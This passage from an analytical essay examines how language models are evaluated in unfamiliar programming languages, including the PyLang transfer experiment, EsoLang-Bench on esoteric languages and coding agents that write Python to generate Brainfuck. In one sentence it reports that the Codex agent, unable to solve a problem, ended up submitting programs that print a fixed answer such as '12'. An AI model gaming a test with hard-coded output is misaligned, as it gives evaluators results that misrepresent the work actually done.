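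To build this baseline for a whole test, the researcher writes a script that copies every program in the prompt, including those in the manual, and gives each copy the function name that the problem requires. The script submits these copies first, then versions with one operator, number or variable changed, up to the number of attempts that the model had. If the script solves 15% of the problems and the model solves 20%, copying may explain most of the model's successes. The problems that only the model solved are more informative, so someone should read its programs for them.

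Li and Ellis used a different test for whether a model succeeds by luck. Their model almost never wrote a correct program at the first attempt and usually needed tens or hundreds. The number of attempts depended more on the probability the model gave the solution after processing that problem's examples than on how common the solution's type of program was in the training data. If the model had been guessing blindly, the reverse should have been true. So a model can need many attempts and still use the information in the problem. Repeating the analysis in a held-out language would require access to the model's probabilities.

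### One language is a sample of one

A test with hundreds of problems in one language gives a precise score for that language only. When GPT-5.4 could run and revise its programs, it solved 11.2% of Sharma and Chopra's 80 problems in Befunge-98, 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and none in Whitespace. A researcher who had tested only Whitespace would have reported a complete failure, and adding more Whitespace problems would not have revealed that the model could solve some problems in the other four languages.

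*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for test questions. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score, and the same is true of a different sample of languages.

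A simple two-level model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a researcher draws L languages at random from some larger family and sets N problems in total, with different problems in each language. The average score then has an uncertainty of

variance of the average = V_L / L + V_P / N

V_L is the variance in the model's true score between languages. V_P is the variance between problems within a language. The square root of the total is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured average and the true average for the whole family.

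Let the standard deviation between languages be 10 percentage points, so V_L is 100. Let V_P be 2,500, roughly the value for pass-or-fail results when half the answers pass.

| Languages | Problems in total | V_L / L | V_P / N | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 6.25 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.25 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 5.9 |
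| 10 | 400 | 10 | 6.25 | 4.0 |

Going from 100 problems to 10,000 in one language hardly reduces the error, but spreading the original 100 over ten languages nearly halves it. A researcher who cares only about the one language can ignore V_L, and 400 problems then give a standard error of 2.5 points. But estimating V_L requires results from more than one language, so a researcher who tests only one cannot calculate the uncertainty about others.

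Using the same problems in every language makes the languages easier to compare, but it slightly changes the calculation. A problem that is hard in every language lowers every score, so the variance from this shared difficulty shrinks only with the number of distinct problems.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) derives a fuller version of this model for benchmarks of AI agents. It estimates reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that score differences entirely reflect lasting differences between the models. With the same number of tasks, the projected reliability of a ranking rose from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports the same kind of limit when one AI model marks the answers of others, because extra questions cannot average out a single judge's preferences. The same algebra applies to tests on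 programming languages, although these figures cannot be carried over to them.

Repeating a test is a poor substitute for testing more languages. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), repeat runs accounted for only about 1% of the variance in scores, far less than differences between questions or in how well each system suited each benchmark. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

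Comparing two models on the same language controls for the language's overall difficulty, but one model may still have an advantage in that particular language, perhaps because its training data contained more Forth and the new language also uses a stack. Only testing both models on more languages can show whether the better one is better in general.

Writing ten interpreters by hand is a lot of work, but software can generate languages. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* describes a program that builds a new grammar for every test item. It chooses among three styles of punctuation and layout, and uses either ordinary keywords or random strings such as "v_xkqm". A test could therefore include thousands of languages with one problem in each. But they would all come from the same generator, so even from a precise average, a researcher could learn little about how well the model would handle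 a stack language.

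## Comparing the new language with a known one: the PyLang experiment

In May 2026, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues at Amazon Web Services compared models' scores in PyLang with their scores in Python on the same 352 problems. They also examined the problems that models solved in Python but not in PyLang. They conclude that models understand which algorithm to use but cannot turn it into working code in an unfamiliar language. Their evidence is good for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but much weaker for two of the three models they trained.

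### The language

PyLang looks like C or JavaScript. Curly braces mark blocks of code, semicolons end statements, and there are only six keywords: "function", "return", "print", "if", "else" and "while". This function finds the largest of the n numbers in a list:

```
function largest(a, n) {
  best = a[0];
  i = 1;
  while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] > best) { best = a[i]; }
    i = i + 1;
  }
  return best;
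}
```

In Python, "max(a)" does the same. PyLang has no "for" loop and no standard library (the ready-made functions that come with most languages). The researchers estimate that sorting a list in PyLang takes 15 to 25 lines, and splitting a string at its spaces takes 10 to 15.

Even reading a number takes many steps in PyLang. A program receives its whole input as one string, so for each character in the number it has to work out the digit, multiply the running total by ten and add the digit. The usual opening of a Codeforces solution takes 35 lines in PyLang, while Python needs only "n = int(input())". PyLang solutions are three to five times as long as Python ones.

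Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues deliberately made the grammar easy and the programming hard. If a model learned to write valid PyLang but its programs still failed, they could rule out syntax as the cause.

Some of PyLang's rules would surprise a Python programmer. Suppose a program counts how often each number x occurs, using the line "count[x] = count[x] + 1". If nothing has been stored at count[x] yet, a Python dictionary stops the program with an error. PyLang treats the missing value as a huge negative number and adds 1, so the program prints a wrong answer with no sign of where the mistake is.

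### Models that read the interpreter

Three commercial models received the interpreter's source code and some sample code in the prompt. They had to reply with a program and no explanation, and they got no error messages or test results.

| Model | Solved in PyLang | Solved in Python | Transfer gap (points) | Syntax errors in PyLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | 85.5% | 38.9 | 27% |
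| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 87.5% | 29.5 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.1% | 78.7% | 27.6 | 10% |

The published scores for GPT-5.4 in Python contradict each other. Scores of 45.5% on the Codeforces problems and 83.1% on the MBPP problems would give an overall score of about 56%, but the published overall score is 78.7%. That would require about 77% on Codeforces, which fits better with the 81.6% of individual Codeforces tests that the model passed, so the overall score is probably the correct one.

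All three models are now out of date. The two Claude models were released in 2025. GPT-5.4 was still one of the strongest agents tested in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* in June 2026, but by October Daws was reporting on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's MultiLangBench score comes from scarce languages, so it doesn't show how the model would do in PyLang. Nobody appears to have published PyLang results for late-2026 models.

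### What the prompt contributed

The researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 with four versions of the prompt. All four contained the interpreter.

| Added to the interpreter | Solved in PyLang |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5% |
| Code snippets | 40.3% |
| Rules | 37.4% |
| Code snippets and rules | 58.0% |

The snippets show how to split the input into lines and words, convert digits to a number and add an item to a list. The main rule is that PyLang does not support double indexing, such as "arr[i][j]", which looks up an item in a list inside another list. The prompt says to do this in two steps instead.

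The rules alone added 21 points. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues attribute this gain to the indexing rule, but their printed prompt also includes a rule against writing comments, which PyLang does not support. Models often put comments in their code, so this second rule may have contributed to the gain.

The researchers also conclude that showing a model how to work within PyLang's limits helps "far more" than telling it what those limits are. For Sonnet 4.5, the snippets raised the score by only three points more than the rules did. Sonnet 4's results support the conclusion better. The rules alone lowered its score from 12.5% to 8.2%, while the snippets and rules together raised it to 46.6%.

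Some of the gain from the snippets probably came from the model having less work to do. The snippets gave it finished code for operations that PyLang lacks, as well as examples of PyLang's syntax.

Models do not always obey such rules. Even with both additions, Sonnet 4.5 used double indexing and so failed 21 problems that it had solved in Python. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary programming. When an instruction ruled out a model's usual way of doing something, the model broke it in 8% to 11% of cases, compared with less than 1% for other kinds of instruction. Most of those failures involved web page styling, so the rates may not apply to PyLang.

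Prompt wording unrelated to the language can matter as much. When the instruction to use "print" halved Sonnet 4's score, its syntax errors also rose from 237 to 510. The researchers attribute the drop to excess printing, which would not cause syntax errors, so their explanation is incomplete at best.

With only the interpreter in the prompt, Sonnet 4.5's transfer gap would have been 71 points instead of 29.5. A better prompt or feedback might have reduced the gap further. In *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), a model had to add up the digits of a number in Julia, a language with much less public code than Python. Its first program was valid but failed all four tests. It succeeded on its second attempt, after seeing only how many tests had failed.

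### Training on PyLang

The team also fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. For each size, they trained one copy on the 2,250 PyLang solutions and another on Python solutions to the same problems.

| Model | PyLang before training | PyLang after | Python after | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0% | 36.1% | 47.7% | 11.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 38.6% | 57.4% | 18.8 |
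| Qwen3 32B | 7.4% | 47.2% | 63.6% | 16.4 |

Before training, at least 77% of each model's programs failed to parse, even with the interpreter in the prompt. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* also found that syntax errors caused the vast majority of untrained models' failures in Gleam and MoonBit. After training, fewer than 5% of the PyLang programs had syntax errors, but more than half still failed.

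The researchers then tried five ways of closing the remaining gap:

- In multi-task training, the model also learned to describe a solution in English and to turn such a description into code.
- In preference training (DPO), it learned from 4,400 pairs of its own programs to favour the one that passed the tests.
- In reinforcement learning (GRPO), it wrote eight programs for each problem and received a reward for the share of tests that each one passed.
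- In infilling, it learned to supply missing parts of programs.
- In a method called JEPA, it learned to predict its own internal representation of one text from that of another.

These are the results for the 8B model:

| Training | PyLang | Python | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 38.6% | 57.4% | 18.8 |
| Multi-task | 38.9% | 43.8% | 4.9 |
| Preference training | 39.8% | 61.9% | 22.1 |
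| Reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 60.2% | 18.7 |
| Infilling | 38.4% | 49.4% | 11.0 |
| JEPA | 39.5% | 48.3% | 8.8 |

The PyLang scores all lie within about three points (11 problems) of each other. Differences this small could be due to chance, particularly since each score comes from the best of three saved versions of the model. The gap between the Python and PyLang scores narrowed substantially only where the Python score fell, so a smaller gap did not mean that the model was better at PyLang.

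Adding JEPA to training on the multi-task data improved the Python score by 4.5 points and the PyLang score by 0.6. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues say that JEPA shrank the gap by lowering the Python score from 57.4% to 48.3%, but training on the same data without JEPA gave a Python score of 43.8%.

The researchers also treat each failed method as evidence against a particular cause. For example, they conclude from the JEPA result that poor internal representations are not the problem, but JEPA may have failed to improve the representations. The failures show that these five methods did not help much with this amount of data. The researchers did not test whether more PyLang solutions would have helped.

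Another possibility is to train one model on matching programs in several languages. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) reports that doing this before reinforcement learning improved transfer between programming languages in Llama-3.1. The Amazon team had matching PyLang and Python solutions for every training problem, but always trained a separate model on each language.

### Following individual problems across languages

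A transfer gap gives the net loss but does not show whether a model solves the same problems in both languages. A paired analysis does, by counting the four possible outcomes for each problem. These are the counts for Sonnet 4.5:

| | Solved in PyLang | Failed in PyLang |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in Python | 196 | 112 |
| Failed in Python | 8 | 36 |

Sonnet 4.5 solved 308 problems in Python. It also solved 196 of them (64%) in PyLang, which leaves 112 that it solved only in Python. It solved eight problems only in PyLang. The transfer gap is the difference between the last two counts, 112 − 8 = 104 problems, or 29.5% of 352.

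Pairing also gives a more precise estimate of the gap. If b problems are solved only in Python, c only in PyLang and n is the total, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For b = 112, c = 8 and n = 352, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 if the two scores came from separate sets of problems. The result is compatible with a gap of roughly 24 to 35 points. This range includes uncertainty from the choice of problems, but not from the choice of language or prompt.

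The published scores and error counts are enough to work out the same figures for the other models, except GPT-5.4:

| Model | Solved in Python | Also solved in PyLang | Share carried over | Solved only in PyLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 308 | 196 | 64% | 8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 301 | 155 | 51% | 9 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 224 | 134 | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 202 | 104 | 51% | 32 |
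| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 168 | 85 | 51% | 42 |

The ranking by transfer gap is quite different. Qwen3 4B has the smallest gap in this table, at 11.6 points, but it failed in PyLang on about half of the problems it solved in Python. Its gap is small partly because it solved fewer problems in Python, and partly because it solved 42 problems only in PyLang, which offset some of those failures. Reporting only the gap would make this model look much better at transfer than Sonnet 4.5.

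The Qwen results also involve two separately trained copies of each model. Some of their disagreements would probably have occurred even if both had trained on Python, because two training runs rarely produce models that solve exactly the same problems. Sonnet 4.5 would also lose a few of its 308 problems if it attempted them in Python again. Repeating the Python test would show how many of the 112 losses to expect by chance.

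### Right algorithm, faulty program

To find out why models failed some problems in PyLang that they had solved in Python, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 compare each PyLang program with the Python program for the same problem and decide whether the two used the same algorithm. In a check on 50 pairs, Claude's decision matched the majority decision of three people 94% of the time.

For Sonnet 4.5, the judge found the same algorithm in 79% of the Python and PyLang pairs, almost the same as the 80% it found when comparing Python with Java or C++, both familiar languages. Removing the snippets from the prompt lowered the agreement only slightly, to 75%. The additions to the prompt had raised the score from 16.5% to 58.0%, so they evidently affected how well the model implemented an algorithm much more than which algorithm it used.

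The counts below cover only the problems each model solved in Python but failed in PyLang. Since the Python program was correct, a PyLang program with the same algorithm must have failed for a reason other than the algorithm.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, faulty program | 84 | 117 | 36 | 26 | 42 |
| Different algorithm | 18 | 17 | 43 | 57 | 25 |
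| Unclear | 10 | 12 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 112 | 146 | 90 | 98 | 83 |

The diagnosis fits both Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 had the right algorithm but wrote a faulty program in 75% of its lost problems. But for the 8B and 32B Qwen models, different algorithms were more common than faulty programs, and more than twice as common for the 8B model. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues say in their main discussion that the fine-tuned models mostly fail with the right algorithm and the wrong output, but in an appendix they name different algorithms as the dominant cause. The counts for the two larger models support the appendix.

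The researchers suggest that a fine-tuned model switches to another approach when the right one becomes hard to write. They note that when both copies of a model solve a problem, the copies use the same algorithm 73% to 86% of the time. But problems that both copies solve are likely to be easier and to have an obvious method. On harder problems, the PyLang copy may not have found the right method. Training two copies on Python and comparing their algorithms would show how much disagreement to expect without a new language.

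Of Sonnet 4.5's 84 faulty programs, 38 printed a wrong answer, 12 printed nothing and 4 ran out of time. Another 29 used something that PyLang reportedly does not support, mostly double indexing. If those 29 programs had been correct, Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 66% instead of 58%.

Some of those 29 failures may be due to the interpreter. The language reference lists the remainder (modulo) operator, "%", as part of PyLang, yet the error counts include "unsupported modulo". According to the prompt, double indexing does not work, but the 35-line opening that the researchers present as typical of the fine-tuned models contains "lines[0][j]". Running these cases through the interpreter would show whether the language or its description is wrong.

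It is also unclear whether the wrong answers come from careless coding or from not having learned PyLang's rules. A program that reads an empty list position and continues with a huge negative number would count as having the right algorithm but the wrong output. The mistake may come from misunderstanding how PyLang handles empty positions, rather than from a slip in writing the code. Marinov and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that models rely on what they learned in pretraining instead of consistently applying the rules they are given. If so, the models partly lack knowledge of the language, not just fluency in writing it.

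### Similar representations inside the model

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the internal representations of the two fine-tuned copies of the 8B model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. CKA is high if texts that have similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

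In its simplest form, the calculation starts with two tables of numbers, X and Y, one from each model. Each row is the representation of one piece of text, and the average of each column has been subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating one model's representations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged.

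On 60 test problems, the PyLang and Python copies had a CKA of about 0.97 or more at every layer reported, including 0.99 at the last. By that layer, their similarity to the original model had fallen to 0.63 and 0.66. The researchers take this as a sign that both copies solve problems in similar ways internally and differ only in what they can express. They caution that CKA measures geometric similarity and "does not guarantee functional equivalence".

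That caveat matters a great deal here because the two copies write programs in different languages, and one solves far more problems than the other, yet CKA is almost 1 even at the last layer. CKA is evidently insensitive to some of the differences that determine what a model writes. The two copies of the 8B model also chose the same algorithm on only 38% of the problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they share a way of solving them.

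A simpler explanation for the similarity is that both copies started from the same model and trained for 105 steps on solutions to the same problems. Both learned to answer a problem statement with only code, which may account for much of the change they share. Comparing them with a third copy, trained for the same number of steps on unrelated code, would help test this.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) recommends also controlling for code length and anisotropy before making claims about how models represent different programming languages. Code length differs greatly between PyLang and Python. Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's representations to point in similar directions, which can make unrelated texts look alike.

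The researchers also measured perplexity, which falls as a model predicts a text better and is 1 for perfect prediction. Training on PyLang reduced perplexity on the PyLang copy's own programs from 1.50 to 1.10, a fall of 27%, while the Python copy's fell by 13%. They conclude that learning PyLang changed the model much more than training on Python did. However, the two copies ended up about equally far from the original model by CKA. PyLang programs are also easier to predict because many begin with nearly the same 35 lines.

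### Missing features or an unfamiliar language

Even if Sonnet 4.5 usually has the right algorithm, its transfer gap may come from PyLang's missing features and not from unfamiliarity.

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tried to account for this by having a model sort the problems according to how much their Python solutions rely on built-in functions that PyLang lacks.

| Model | Gap, low reliance (238 problems) | Gap, medium (83) | Gap, high (31) |
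|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 34.9 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.0 | 19.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.2 | 15.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.8 | 1.2 | 38.7 |

For the Qwen models, the gap is much larger on problems that rely heavily on the missing features, so those features clearly seem to matter. For Sonnet 4.5, the gap is no larger on these problems, which supports the researchers' view that it has another cause. But this group has only 31 problems, and Sonnet 4.5's gap there is eight problems.

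The researchers regard the low group as a purer measure of unfamiliarity because the two languages supposedly offer the same basic operations for these problems. That cannot be quite right, because solutions to Codeforces problems have to read their input by hand in PyLang, whatever the algorithm. Codeforces supplied 251 of the 352 problems, and only 114 problems fall outside the low group, so at least 137 problems in the low group come from Codeforces. Sonnet 4.5 had snippets for reading input but still had to adapt and combine them correctly. Its gap was 33 points on Codeforces and 20 on MBPP, which is what we would expect if reading the input caused some of the failures, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

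Program length alone could produce a gap about as large as the one seen for Sonnet 4.5. If the model's errors are independent and equally likely on every line, its 87.5% score in Python would fall to 67% (0.875³) for programs three times as long and 51% (0.875⁵) for programs five times as long. Its actual score of 58% is between these two estimates.

This does not prove that length is the explanation. The same calculation predicts at most 26% for Qwen3 32B in PyLang, but the model scored 47.2%, perhaps because many of the extra lines are standard code that it had memorised. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found that solution complexity correlated with failure on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, but only weakly on MBPP. Still, a gap of 30 points is not in itself evidence that the model has trouble with a new language.

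Taking features away can lower a model's scores even when the language isn't new. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, gave 199 of the easiest Codeforces problems to GPT-4 and then banned techniques it had used, such as "for" loops. Its pass@1 fell from 16.1% with no ban to 11.6% with one and 7.1% with two. Some of the programs that passed the tests broke the ban, and when only correct programs that obeyed it are counted, the score fell from 16.2% to 8.1% and then 3.6%. GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the effect may be different today.

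*Function-constrained Program Synthesis* (2023) reports that performance dropped by 11% to 89% when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could use only unfamiliar functions described in the prompt. Letting the models write their own helper functions recovered much of the loss. PyLang's snippets may have helped Sonnet 4.5 in the same way.

The PyLang experiment needs a restricted control, in this case Python limited to the features that PyLang offers. The transfer gap then splits into two parts:

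Python − PyLang = (Python − restricted Python) + (restricted Python − PyLang)

The first part is the cost of the missing features, and the second is the cost of the unfamiliar language. Adding PyLang's missing functions to its interpreter would provide a useful fourth score. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | With the full set of features | With PyLang's features only |
|---|---|---|
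| Python | 88% | 70% |
| PyLang | 80% | 58% |

The overall gap is 30 points. Removing the features from Python accounts for 18 points, and then switching from restricted Python to PyLang accounts for another 12. In the reverse order, switching languages accounts for 8 points and removing the features accounts for 22. The unfamiliar language is therefore responsible for 8 to 12 of the 30 points, depending on the order, and the extra work of doing without the features is responsible for the other 18 to 22.

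If restricted Python had scored 85% and the fuller version of PyLang 61%, the conclusion would be the opposite: unfamiliarity would lower the score by 27 points and missing features by only 3. The published scores for ordinary Python and PyLang are compatible with either result.

Much of the material for the control already exists. PyLang's 2,250 training solutions use only simple operations, so a program could translate most of them into restricted Python almost line by line. The researchers could then fine-tune a third copy of each Qwen model on the translations. For Sonnet 4.5, they could put Python versions of the snippets in the prompt.

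A checker would have to reject any program that used a forbidden feature. In *CreativeBench* (2026), the prompt for designing such bans requires each one to leave the problem solvable and include a suggestion for checking it. The researcher should count rejected programs separately from those that obeyed the limits but gave a wrong answer. A model that keeps writing "for" loops in restricted Python has trouble breaking a habit, which would also hurt it in PyLang. If it obeys the limits but makes mistakes in the longer programs, the extra work is the more likely cause.

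## Allowing tools: the esoteric-language experiments

The models in the PyLang experiment could not run the programs they wrote. Two studies of esoteric languages show how much difference tools can make. In EsoLang-Bench, Sharma and Chopra reported that GPT-5.4 solved at most 5 of 80 problems in Brainfuck. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, they and Sushrut Thorat reported that it solved 79 of the same 80 when given a folder for its files, a shell (a command line for running programs) and unlimited use of a Brainfuck interpreter. The model used these tools to write Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code.

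### Five awkward languages

A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. It acts on one cell at a time, using eight commands:

| Commands | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move one cell to the right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it |
| `,` and `.` | Read one character into the cell, or print the cell as a character |
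| `[` and `]` | Repeat the commands in between until the current cell holds 0 |

One model's first attempt at adding two integers was:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The two commas read two characters into neighbouring cells. The loop then takes 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches 0. The full stop prints the first cell. This adds the characters' codes rather than the numbers they represent. Given "5 7", the program reads the 5 (code 53) and the space (code 32) and prints a capital U (code 85). A correct program has to turn digits into numbers, handle minus signs and totals above 255, and turn the result back into digits. Python does most of that work with "int" and "print".

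The other four languages are awkward in different ways. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, with arrows that send execution up, down, left or right. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions. A Shakespeare program looks like a play, in which a noun such as "cat" is worth 1 and each adjective doubles it, so "a big big cat" is 4.

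Sharma and Chopra chose these languages because they have little public code and companies have no commercial reason to train models on them. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they estimated that Python has over 10 million GitHub repositories, 1,000 to 100,000 times as many as the esoteric languages. For the revised version in May, they counted repositories tagged with each language's name and found 125 for Whitespace. Tagging is optional, so the true number is higher. The later agent study counted files instead and found about 100,000 Python files for every Brainfuck file in a large code collection. Befunge-98 and Whitespace were about ten times rarer than Brainfuck, and Shakespeare was about a hundred times rarer.

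The 80 problems are the same in every language. They fall into four groups of 20, which the researchers ranked by the complexity of the algorithm before testing any model. Adding two integers is in the easiest group, and the Fibonacci sequence is in the next.

### Scores without agent tools

Sharma and Chopra tried five prompting strategies, all of which gave the model documentation for the language. In the simplest, the model writes one program. The second adds three solved examples. In the third, which they call self-scaffolding, the model sees the interpreter's output and can revise its program up to five times. The fourth sends that output to a second model, which comments on the mistakes but may not write code. In the fifth, one model plans the algorithm, another turns the plan into a program and a third criticises the result.

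These are the percentages that the March version gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Strategy | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Three examples | 2.5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Interpreter feedback | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Feedback and a critic | 3.8 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Planner, coder and critic | 5.0 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

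None of the other four models beat GPT-5.2's best score in any language. No model solved a problem outside the easiest group, although the best had solved all 80 problems in Python.

The revised paper replaces GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 but reports the same best score as before in each of the five languages. It also lowers the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 0.7 to 0.2, yet the results of two statistical tests match the old ones to three decimal places. Some figures may be left over from the older model, so comparisons with GPT-5.4's later scores need some caution.

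The average gain of 0.8 percentage points from adding examples was not statistically significant. Sharma and Chopra conclude that examples may not make up for missing knowledge of a language. However, the examples listed in the revised paper are also among the 80 test problems. The Brainfuck examples are printing "Hello World", echoing a line and adding two integers. A model could have solved these three problems, worth 3.75 percentage points, just by copying from its prompt. Either the researchers left out an example when testing a model on that problem, or the models often failed even to copy.

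On the benchmark's website, Sharma and Chopra sort the failures by type. In Brainfuck, 84% of the failed programs ran but gave the wrong output. In Befunge-98, 93% failed while running, which the researchers attribute to endless loops in the grid. In Shakespeare, 59% failed while running, and in Unlambda, 75% were not valid programs. The researchers say that models understand Brainfuck's syntax but fail at algorithmic reasoning. A wrong output is weak evidence of failed reasoning, because one misplaced arrow in a Brainfuck program can make every later command act on the wrong cell, even if the algorithm is sound.

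### Scarce or just difficult

Sharma and Chopra think the scores are low mainly because the languages are scarce and developers have no incentive to train models on them. They argue that difficulty is a poor explanation because the same problems are easy in Python, and because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and open questions in mathematics. They add that models do well in Rust, which has less public code than Python. They also cite a study in which accuracy fell gradually as problems became more complex, whereas scores in Whitespace and Unlambda drop straight to zero above the easiest group of problems.

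Some programmers who discussed the benchmark online objected that esoteric languages are hard by design, and one expected to do about as badly as the models. Another replied that some people do write complete programs in these languages. More usefully, the critics suggested testing real but unpopular languages, such as Ada, and inventing new languages with different properties.

The critics have a point. Success in olympiad mathematics shows that a model can find difficult ideas, but adding two integers in Brainfuck requires only writing a long string of symbols without a mistake. Rust is both more common than Brainfuck and far easier to write, so comparing them can't show whether models score poorly in Brainfuck because it is rare or because it is hard to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 58% of the problems in PyLang without tools, although the language was new. The problems and prompts were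 different, but a model can evidently score well above zero in a language missing from its training data.

One author also wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation and the interpreter. This is good evidence that the documentation is enough for someone who can run code while working. The models in the first two strategies could not run any code, and those in the other strategies had at most five revisions.

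Sharma and Chopra concede that a full causal claim would require researchers to experiment with a synthetic language, matching syntactic complexity and varying how much of the language a model sees in training. A researcher could, for example, invent one language that resembles Python and another that resembles Brainfuck, then train copies of a model on 0, 1,000 or 100,000 programs in each. If scarcity is the main problem, scores in both languages should start low and rise with training. If difficulty is the main problem, the model should do well in the Python-like language from the start and still struggle in the other after extensive training.

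### The same problems with a shell

In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the problems to six coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. Its instructions included a short reference card for the language. It could run programs any number of times but submit only three per problem. After each submission, it learned how many of the six tests its program had passed, without seeing the tests. The tests are public, so the rules barred agents from searching the web or looking for the test files.

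These are the percentages of problems solved. "Xhigh" is a setting that makes GPT-5.4 reason at length before it answers.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
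| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The researchers ran every agent three times in each language, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two between runs. The agents differ far more here than on ordinary coding tests. The best and worst of the six are 88.4 percentage points apart, compared with 6.6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix issues in real Python projects.

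The agents' scores did not track how much public code each language has. Brainfuck has the most of the four languages, but it was the hardest, or tied for the hardest, for five of the six agents. Whitespace has about a tenth as much and was the easiest, or tied for the easiest, for all six. The length and fragility of Brainfuck programs explain this order better than the amount of training data does.

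### Letting Python write the Brainfuck

Access to an interpreter was not enough by itself. The March version of EsoLang-Bench had already tested two coding agents that could run their programs. OpenAI's Codex, the better of the two in Brainfuck, solved 11 of the 80 problems. In ten attempts it failed to write a program that adds two integers, and by the end it was submitting programs that printed a fixed answer such as "12". Sharma and Chopra concluded that when a model has not learned the pattern for such a program in training, "no amount of iteration or retrieval can synthesize it from first principles."

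Three months later, Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, none longer than 115 characters. Its handwritten program for the fourth problem, adding two integers, was 1,884 characters long and failed. Opus then wrote a Python library to generate Brainfuck code. The program it generated with the library was 24,500 characters long and passed every test. The prompt had not suggested this use of metaprogramming.

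A much simplified version of such a library shows how it works:

```
code = ""
position = 0

def go_to(cell):
    global code, position
    if cell > position:
        code += ">" * (cell - position)
    else:
        code += "<" * (position - cell)
    position = cell

def add(cell, amount):
    global code
    go_to(cell)
    code += "+" * amount
```

The variable "position" records which cell the Brainfuck program will be on. If the agent now writes "add(0, 3)", "add(4, 2)" and "add(1, 5)", the Python program builds this piece of Brainfuck:

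```
+++>>>>++<<<+++++
```

It puts 3 in cell 0, moves four cells to the right and adds 2, then moves back three cells and adds 5. The agent only has to specify the cell, and Python counts the arrows. The agent can then write functions that empty a cell, copy it or test whether it holds zero, and build larger operations from them. Cells can also have names, such as "carry" or "sign", which are much easier to keep track of than positions.

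To solve a problem, the agent writes the algorithm as a series of calls to these functions, runs the Python program to generate the Brainfuck, and tests the result in the interpreter. If the output is wrong, it corrects the Python and regenerates the whole Brainfuck program. A correction to a shared function carries over to every later program that uses it.

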